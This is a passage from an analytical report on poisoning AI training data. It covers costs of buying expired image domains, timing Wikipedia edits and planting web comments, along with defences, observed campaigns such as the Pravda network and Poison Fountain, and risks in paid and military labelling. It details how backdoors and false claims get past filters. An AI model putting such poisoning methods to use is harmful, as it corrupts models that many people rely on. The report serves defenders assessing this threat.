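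The small old collections are cheaper to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but the large new ones are cheaper if it needs a fixed number of pictures. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could control a 32 times larger share of PubFig than of LAION-5B's English part, but about 1,200 times fewer pictures. Each picture costs about 5 dollars in PubFig and less than half a cent in the English part of LAION-5B.

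Older lists also contain more dead addresses, because domains keep expiring after a list is published. But even new lists contain some. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its pictures for under 1,000 dollars. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the earliest sites had disappeared by the time they finished.

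Controlling a domain helps an attacker only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original data sets and logged the incoming requests. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a data set, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests to their domains. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, because this method misses developers who spread a download over several machines. The largest data sets had fewer full downloads than some small ones, because developers mostly take smaller selections from them.

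The purchase is less useful to an attacker who wants to poison one particular developer's model, because it affects only later downloads. A developer who reuses a copy from 2021 would not be affected. The attacker would have to keep paying the annual fee and wait for that developer to download the data again.

### Why 60 dollars is not the price of an attack

Carlini and colleagues report that, at July 2023 prices, anyone could have controlled at least 0.01% of each data set for less than 60 dollars a year. In the caption to their plot, they qualify this with "often", which may be safer for the largest data sets. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures, which works out to 0.15 cents per picture at 60 dollars. Spending 1,000 dollars would raise the average to as much as half a cent, because a buyer starts with the lowest prices per picture.

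At 0.15 cents each, the 1,000 pictures that Carlini and colleagues used in their own attack would cost $1.50, but registrars sell whole domains, not individual pictures. The buyer also has to accept whatever captions the list attaches to the pictures on those domains. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a certain photograph for an apple needs captions that mention apples, and few of the cheapest 40,000 pictures are likely to have such a caption. Carlini and Terzis avoided this problem in their earlier experiments because their attacker wrote the captions too.

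Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could use existing captions. They chose ten kinds of object, each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap expired domains. The domains for all ten objects could cost no more than $1,000 in total. For each object, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned it (0.00025% of the data set) with a single unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained one model on the altered copy, and it gave the attacker's label to six of the ten unrelated pictures.

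They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, block ten other, harmless pictures as indecent. For this they used captions marked as unsafe in LAION-400M, again with 1,000 replacements for each picture and a limit of 1,000 dollars. They report success rates of 60% for the object labels and above 90% for the safety filter.

The limit of 1,000 dollars for 10,000 pictures with suitable captions implies a price of at most 10 cents per picture, up to 67 times the headline price. Divided among the six successes on object labels, the same limit comes to at most 170 dollars each. The true cost could be well below these figures, since 1,000 dollars was only an upper limit.

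The success rates are less certain than the prices. To save computing time, the team put all twenty attacks into a single training run, so the model saw about 20,000 poisoned pictures. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The experiment also tested only 1,000 poisoned pictures per attack, so buying fewer might be enough.

### Wikipedia's timetable

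In 2022, Wikipedia copied its English edition twice a month. Each copy took most of a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could work out roughly when an article would be copied and make a malicious edit just before then, leaving volunteers little time to undo it.

Carlini and colleagues compared past snapshots with Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves, and found that they could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. Over 18 months of edits, about a third of the reversions took longer than an hour. From these two measurements they estimated that an attacker who tried once on every article would get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of them.

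A single well-timed edit to Wikipedia probably has a better than 6.5% chance of ending up in the scraped data, because that estimate is based on worst-case prediction errors and allows no second attempt. But 6.5% is much higher than the share of Wikipedia that somebody could really poison. The attacker would have to edit millions of articles within a day, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who abuse it. The estimate is more useful for judging an attack on 250 articles, which would take about 3,800 edits.

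Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets. Of the 35 that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher inclusion probability than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so its copying times are easier to predict. Training sets for multilingual models also tend to contain a larger proportion of Wikipedia text.

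The 6.5% is a share of articles, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as a share of Wikipedia's tokens. They multiplied it by 4.3%, their figure for Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data, to estimate that an attacker could reach 0.27% of that data, and used this to justify a budget of 0.1%. They seem to have mistaken billions for percent when reading the token counts for Dolma, the open collection of text for training language models that their data came from. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of a total of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%.

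With the correct figure for Wikipedia's share of Dolma, tampering with 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.009% of Dolma, even if the attacker replaced the whole text of every poisoned article. That is about a thirtieth of what Zhang and colleagues estimated. Most of their attacks used 0.1% of the data, more than tampering with Wikipedia alone could supply, but their gibberish backdoor was still clearly effective at 0.001%. They also point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training and that copies of its articles appear elsewhere on the web, both of which would raise the poisoned share somewhat.

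### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web rather than from lists or encyclopedias. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on crawled pages they don't own. They estimated the probability that such a comment ends up in the pretraining data in three steps.

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's snapshot of December 2025 for signs of comment software, and found it on 3.4% of them.
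2. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and converted the pages to plain text with a standard tool. The comment was still there in 71.9% of cases.
3. They ran the text through the filters of Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. Of the pages with comments, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and the like. Of those, 40.4% passed a language filter that keeps only English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a filter for quality. Together, 5.5% got through.

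Multiplying the three shares, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for a gibberish backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, has to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages have a comment section, so the attacker writes about that many comments and could avoid most of the visits by looking only for pages that take comments.

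These filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page it is on, and its wording makes little difference. Pages with genuine comments got through 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but the survival rate hardly improved.

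The estimate leaves out several obstacles to the attack. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 let visitors post without an account, so an attacker without accounts would need more than 800,000 random pages. Website owners may also delete a comment or block automated posting, which Graf and colleagues couldn't observe because they tested only on saved pages and their own test sites. The crawler has to revisit the page after the comment appears. The developer may also train on only part of the finished corpus. Zhang and colleagues used about 5% of Dolma, so about one planted document in twenty would have reached their models.

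The target of 250 documents may also be too low for comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but the comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If a backdoor depends on the total amount of poisoned text, and not just the number of poisoned documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and about 6.5 million page visits.

Graf and colleagues did not measure the cost of a visit. Assuming a tenth of a cent per visit, 250 surviving comments would cost 190 dollars and 8,400 would cost about 6,500 dollars. This gap comes entirely from not knowing whether documents or tokens matter, and uncertainty about the price of a visit would widen the range further.

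Anyone can pay to place advertisements on thousands of sites, but the inclusion probability for text in automatically placed advertisements is practically zero, whatever the attacker's budget. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertising software has filled them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but about three-quarters were in sealed frames whose text isn't part of the page. Some slots did contain readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic suggestions and stray program code, not anything an advertiser had written. Graf and colleagues didn't examine sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site owner places by hand.

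### Checking pictures against their fingerprints

The simplest protection against resold domains is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The publisher adds the hash of each original picture to the list, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. Someone who buys expired domains then can't get substitute pictures past a developer who checks the hashes, however much they spend. Hashes don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash.

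Requiring matching hashes also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Carlini and colleagues compared their original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million were unchanged, so a developer who required matching hashes would have lost almost two-thirds of the available pictures. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

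When Carlini and colleagues began, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the download scripts in use ignored them. By the final version of the paper in 2024, six more datasets had cryptographic hashes: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes. RefinedWeb, MMC4 and OBELISC had none, although they came out after the first version of the paper described the attack.

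Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They explain that LAION-400M's publishers also made the hashes optional, because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The number of lists with hashes is therefore an upper limit on how many are safe to download, and a buyer has to ask the developer whether they turned the check on.

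The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large data set of the previous decade lacked these checks. Both are right, so the price of this attack depends much more on whether developers check the data than on what registrars charge.

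### Less predictable snapshots

Carlini and colleagues propose copying Wikipedia articles in random order, so that an attacker can't know when an edit has to be in place. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, an edit that stood for 2.5 hours would have about a 10.5% chance of being copied, so the researchers estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

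The 10.5% figure is higher than the 6.5% for well-timed edits without any defence, but the two rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious estimate, while the 10.5% treats every malicious edit as lasting for the average time. Random order would almost certainly make the attack harder, but these figures don't show how much more an attacker would have to spend.

They also propose holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In the edit history, volunteers made half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. If the same factor applied to well-timed edits, poisoning 250 articles would take about 19,000 edits instead of 3,800. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks correct to human readers, and both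 would work less well on articles that few people watch.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. In January 2026, its staff went from two snapshots a month to one and released files from a new export system, which they recommended as more stable (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). A design note on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, describes a system that follows edits as they happen and periodically checks for any it has missed. But staff said they had no plans to move the file with the current text of all articles off the old system. An attacker targeting developers who use that file now has half as many opportunities to get a malicious edit into a snapshot, though each edit may be as likely to succeed as before.

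Developers can also avoid the public timetable by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial service, which offers bulk copies on a schedule the customer controls. An attacker who doesn't know that schedule can't time an edit to it.

### Filtering and rewriting web text

General web crawls are harder to protect because, as Carlini and colleagues note, there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no community of editors to correct it. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. They leave open how to do this in practice.

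Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before adding the rest of the page to the data. This would completely block poisoning through comment sections, but it would also remove a lot of genuine discussion. A developer could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so a change to WordPress could raise the attacker's costs across much of the web. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

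They did test rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose and trains on the result. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages that had passed all the filters, one paragraph at a time. The table combines the pages' survival rates with the 0.13% estimate to show how much work an attacker would need to get 250 poisoned documents through.

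| What has to survive | Survival rate | Random pages to try | Comments to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any comment, no rewriting | not applicable | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 290,000 | 9,900 |
| The trigger of a backdoor for harmful answers | 6.7% | 2.8 million | 96,000 |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 16 million | 540,000 |
| Word-for-word repetition of a prompt | 1.0% | 19 million | 650,000 |

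Rewriting makes a gibberish backdoor more than 80 times as expensive but raises the cost of spreading an opinion by only about half. A model that tidies up prose removes random characters as noise but keeps a fluent false claim because the claim is part of the content. The harmful answers in the third type of poison survived 70% of the time, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. The protection also depends on the developer leaving the original pages out of the training set, since they still contain the poison.

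The best evidence that 250 documents are enough is for the gibberish backdoor, which is also one of the easiest kinds to remove by rewriting. Nobody has established a similar threshold for the opinions that survive rewriting, so the 290,000 pages in the table are the number an attacker needs to place 250 documents, not the number needed to change a model's views.

### How quickly the prices date

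US and allied security agencies repeated the 60-dollar figure in their May 2025 guidance, as BABL AI reports in *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. By then the registrar prices behind it were almost two years old, and the survey of expired domains was nearly three. It is unclear whether the true price has gone up or down. More domains expire as a list gets older, which makes control cheaper, but other people buy the best ones, and the attack stops working on developers who start checking hashes.

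The Wikipedia estimate may be out of date. Carlini and colleagues measured in 2022 how predictable the copying was, and today's jobs may not take the same time or follow the same order. Wikipedia also makes up less of newer training sets. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a collection from 2020. In Dolma 3 it accounts for 0.067% of the documents. Wikipedia is now a much weaker route for an attack if success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, but the 3,800 edits are still enough, whatever the size of the data set, if success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

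Every term in the estimate for comments is specific to one crawl and one set of filters. If a developer changed the quality filter to pass twice as many pages, that would halve the attacker's work without changing the cost of a comment. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can download the filters of open projects such as Dolma and test against them, and that languages with little text online may be easier to flood than English.

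Most of these measurements are easy to repeat. A developer can look up the domains on a list in the week of the download, check what registrars charge for the expired ones, and run saved pages containing a few thousand marked comments through its own filters. The results would help it estimate the cost of controlling part of the data set it is about to use, which can't be read off a figure from 2023.

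## Observed attempts to corrupt training data

Domains that host images for popular data sets are cheap enough that somebody may already have bought some to plant poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues looked for such buyers in two data sets and found none.

### The search for bought domains

An attack of this kind should leave pictures on the domain that differ from the ones the publisher indexed, and a new owner in the registration record. Carlini and colleagues still had the original pictures for Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could check for both signs on every domain that hosted more than ten of them. When they compared the pictures by appearance, one domain showed both signs. Its new owner was a speculator whose server answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but neither had really changed owners. Their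 registrations had lapsed for a while, and the sites had re-encoded their pictures.

For LAION-400M, the team had only a numerical summary of each original picture. By August 2022, 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none looked malicious. Many still had their original owners or were up for sale.

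The search of the smaller data set is more convincing, but it skipped domains with ten pictures or fewer, and Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with only three poisoned pictures in a data set of about that size. The LAION search could have missed much more. Even if the team had drawn 3,000 of the 4.2 million changed domains at random and found nothing, about 4,000 malicious ones could still have been among the rest.

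How far an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose the probability of an attack was q before the search, and the search would have found an attack with probability d. After the search finds nothing, the probability is

q(1 − d) / (1 − q·d)

If the probability of an attack before any search, q, is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 1.1% if the search would detect 90% of attacks, but only to 9.5% if it would detect 5%. Nobody knows the detection rate, d, for either data set. It is probably low for anyone who tests finished models instead of the data, since ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor.

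### False claims that reach chatbots through live search

Many chatbots search the web while answering a question and summarise what they find. A false page can then change the answer without entering a training set, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the search tool blocks it.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of invented claims about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims. Training is very unlikely to be the cause, despite the title, because developers don't retrain and release large models within a day.

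Groups of volunteers do the same thing on purpose. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group, founded in January 2026, has 46,000 followers. In June, AI-written answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) reports that a rabies story about Vance was a favourite on a Reddit forum that makes up misinformation for AI models, but also blames the software for combining its sources badly. Nothing suggests that any model had learned the false claim in training.

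### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, works on a much larger scale. Its sites, about 150 in total, republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its budget is unknown, though copying and machine translation are cheap. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI models rather than human readers. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming".

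A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had worded some to get around safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

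In their own test on 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used the link to support a false claim. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

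All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They argue that if the network had influenced the models in training, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

This last step is weaker than it looks, because poison in training data should also work best on obscure subjects, where few honest documents counter it. The pattern therefore fits both explanations. The links are better evidence for live search, because the answers contained no made-up web addresses, which models often produce when they have no real page to cite. The dates also suggest search. In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site, so chatbots in use in early 2025 can have learned very little about the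 site's content from that source. But AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected more.

The test used 13 questions in one language, so it can't establish a general rate, but it shows that the 33% figure depends heavily on which questions people ask and how they score the answers. Neither audit measured an effect of training.

### Planted text in web archives and training sets

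The number of articles had grown from 37 to about 40,000 by November 2025, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab then tested whether propaganda had reached a trained model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use older material.

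The audit also covered Reliable Russian News, which is part of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, and Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names. The last two rows of the table come from a search for deliberately spoiled web pages, reported in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of the text | Found in Common Crawl | Found in a model or a released training set |
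|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English site | about 40,000 articles by November 2025 | too recent to test |
| Reliable Russian News | nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Llama could not continue the articles |
| One article by RT, Russian state media, on "biolabs" in Ukraine | at least 17 copies in 2023 | Llama continued it almost word for word |
| Glassbridge news pages | many pages, but no article text in those checked | Llama could not continue the articles |
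| Nepenthes, a trap for crawlers | 53 pages in 2025, 495 documents in early 2026 | one page in FineWeb |
| Poison Fountain | 14 documents in early 2026 | too recent to test |

The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's training data. It doesn't show that Llama would assert the claim when somebody asks about Ukraine, which is what a propagandist wants. A model's failure to continue an article also doesn't prove that the article was absent from its training data, since models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in the data. Common Crawl missed the text of the Glassbridge pages because, like most web advertisements, it loads only after the crawler has saved the page.

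DFRLab is too confident when it says the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough for an attack, but those documents planted a backdoor, whereas Pravda's claims about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting. The network might still have an effect on obscure subjects, or in languages with little text online.

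Text from a propaganda network can also reach training data through other sites. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked the network's own domains, but this doesn't remove text that arrives through other sites. *SWARM* (2026) tested this kind of blocking on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders had checked for Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda domains missed most of the pages that supported such a narrative, because mainstream sites carried these narratives too. An auditor who counts pages from known domains will therefore find only part of the material.

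### Poison published openly for crawlers

Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026, openly aims to make AI companies' crawlers collect text that damages the companies' models. Its members are said to work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism. Website owners who take part forward crawlers' requests to the service, which answers each one with newly generated text or program code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these answers in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of those they checked.

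They also looked for such material in Common Crawl, starting from eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had captured 564 different documents from three of them. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most came from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense, mainly to waste their time. The team then scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set for language models, and found one page from the maze. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in the two crawls those documents came from.

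Filters did little to separate the poison from ordinary material. The filters of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But StarCoder2 was trained on shared code, not web pages, so the poison would first have to get onto a site like GitHub. Poison Fountain's prose passed three sets of filters at rates from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending mostly on its format and not on whether it was true. Poisoned samples from three published attacks passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts, so such filters would not have alerted a developer who relied on them.

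Nobody has measured how Poison Fountain affects a model, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train one. Fourteen documents with unrelated errors are very unlikely to affect a model, because the errors don't reinforce any one behaviour and the documents are far too few to cause general damage. But 14 is a minimum, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, and the service generates new text for every request, so nobody can find its output elsewhere by searching for known passages.

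Artists have a comparable tool for pictures, Nightshade, which people downloaded 250,000 times in the five days after its release. In experiments, fewer than 100 images altered with it could corrupt an image generator's response to a chosen prompt. The download count doesn't measure how many poisoned images are in training sets. Later work also found that simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakens this kind of protection.

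### Spam, ghostwriting and breaches in paid labelling

Paid labelling has a longer record of bad data, most of it from people who wanted to save effort. Futurism describes internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained from Scale AI, a large labelling company. According to these documents, contributors to a programme meant to supply Google with expert work submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. A Scale spokesperson quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

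Both accounts could be true, because a company may pay for work that a later check discards. Someone who poisons data as an annotator is still paid for it, so the price per attempted item, c in the cost formula, can be negative. The safeguards affect the inclusion probability instead, and a filter that catches gibberish may well pass a competent answer with a hidden purpose.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers submitted a language model's writing as their own in 33% to 46% of summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The estimate combined workers' keystroke records with a classifier trained to tell human summaries from synthetic ones.

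*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the exercise with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. About 53% of them copied and pasted text. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries with copied text as synthetic, and 9% of the others, or roughly a third overall. In both cases the task was to summarise text, which is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rates are weak evidence of how often workers would use one to draw boxes around vehicles. The rates also date from 2023, when chatbots were much worse.

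A third of the data is far more than the 5% of comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed for their backdoor, but the shares aren't equivalent because careless mistakes largely average out, unlike an attacker's. Chatbot-written work falls between these cases. If a third of the annotators consult the same model, they will share its mistakes, and anyone who had poisoned that model would influence more labels than a single dishonest annotator could.

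Intruders can also reach training data through the company that labels it. In April 2026, Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach exposed details of how Mercor's customers train their models, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

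That was a theft of information, but poisoning requires the ability to change data. Scale AI had accidentally given away some of that ability. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that *Business Insider* reviewed 85 of the company's project documents, including instructions for annotators, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. A changed instruction could lead many honest annotators to make the same mistake, and checking each annotator's work against the instructions would not reveal it.

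## Where defence programmes get their training data

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, began in 2017. According to Allen (2017), people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for its first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million images by the end of January 2018. Some of the people who labelled images for Maven did not know they were working for the military.

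### Crowd workers and cleared staff

The Intercept (2019) reports that in October 2017 Google, then a contractor on Maven, sent satellite images for labelling to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a website where people anywhere could sign up for small paid tasks. The site had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, and such sites paid as little as a dollar an hour. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers didn't know the labels were for Google or the Pentagon.

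That secrecy gives a little protection, since a worker who doesn't know who the client is can't easily set out to sabotage it. But satellite images are a fairly strong hint about the client's identity, and a foreign intelligence service could have signed up its own staff, possibly with several accounts each, without needing to recruit anyone.

Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers around the world, held US military contracts worth 17 million dollars between 2005 and 2020, mostly for speech and language data. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes how Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya, one of whom transcribed recordings in a refugee camp. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks were part of a military contract. One contract mentioned a type of spy plane that Britain also flies, and the British defence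 ministry declined to comment on Appen's work. Gig workers in Africa also unknowingly helped train the Russian state's facial recognition system, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, although that system serves the police, not the armed forces.

The US government now pays for annotators it can vet to label its most sensitive images. The main buyer is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial imagery into intelligence and took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. In September 2024 it invited bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to 708 million dollars over seven years. For comparison, the world spent an estimated 800 million dollars on data labelling in 2022, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* (2024).

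Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, won the contract. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) lists the company's partners as the US subsidiary of BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company Vantor, and Whiteboard Federal. Enabled Intelligence beat the much larger Scale AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025).

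Scale AI has large contracts of its own. Jamison (2025) gives the terms of two Army awards, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports a third contract, five times the size of the deal before it.

| Buyer | Supplier | Value | Date | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | Enabled Intelligence | up to $708 million | September 2025, up to seven years | labelling for Maven and other programmes |
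| US Army | Scale AI | $90.8 million | September 2020 | research and development |
| US Army | Scale AI | $99.5 million | August 2025 to August 2030 | image labelling, data for generative AI, testing, software |
| Pentagon | Scale AI | $500 million | May 2026 | sifting data and assisting decisions |
| US military agencies | Appen | $17 million in total | 2005 to 2020 | speech and language data |

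The NGA figure is a ceiling and the Scale AI contracts include software and engineering, so these sums don't show how much was spent on labels. The company named on a contract also may not be the one that handles the data. Tech Inquiry, citing the Pentagon's inspector general, found that Maven awarded three contracts to ECS Federal and one to a company called MORSE between September 2018 and February 2020, but such contractors may hire others, as Google did.

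When Bloomberg visited Enabled Intelligence, one of its 25 employees was outlining a Russian strategic bomber in a satellite image. He drew hundreds of outlines a day. Companies usually send such work to cheaper annotators in countries like China, Kenya and Malaysia, but the chief executive, Peter Kant, said this was not an option for sensitive or classified government data. The company's job advertisement for a *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* requires applicants to be eligible for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, although the job also includes unclassified images.

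Many of Enabled Intelligence's recruits have disabilities or are autistic. Melwood (2025), a charity that helps to train them in Arlington, Virginia, says that more than 130 people have completed its courses in labelling satellite images. Scale AI does similar work in St. Louis, Missouri, where it says it has hired former baristas, artists and nurses and helped more than a hundred staff members get clearances. Wyman reports in *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis* that Enabled Intelligence has also opened an office there, near NGA's new campus. Both companies publicise where these people work and how they find them, and this information is useful to foreign intelligence services as well as job applicants.

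A security clearance makes an annotator harder to recruit as an agent. It also ties each account to one real person, so an attacker cannot easily open ten accounts. But a cleared annotator who outlines Russian bombers knows what the model is for, so an attacker who did recruit one would get better information than an anonymous crowd worker could give.

### Quality checks and the price of a label

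Enabled Intelligence advertises an accuracy of at least 95%. In August 2026 it hired Seekr as a subcontractor to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks while keeping to that standard, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Partner to Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*.

An overall accuracy target is a weak defence against poisoning. If one annotator in 200 falsified every label, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, and a batch that was 96% correct would still pass. Using AI agents for both labelling and checking could also create a shared weakness, because the same model, or two models with the same flaw, could propose a false label and then approve it without any individual annotator doing anything wrong.

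Other parts of the US military want more automation too. Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors for AI*, reports that the Air Force is looking for companies that can use AI to tag data in its battle-management network. An Army presentation published by CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information centre, lists "trusted labeling resources" alongside automation and synthetic data in the plan for Project Linchpin, the Army's shared system for developing AI models. Hepburn (2025), in *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*, reports that in 2025 the Army named six winners of a contest run with Linchpin for tools that prepare training data, including automated ways to verify it.

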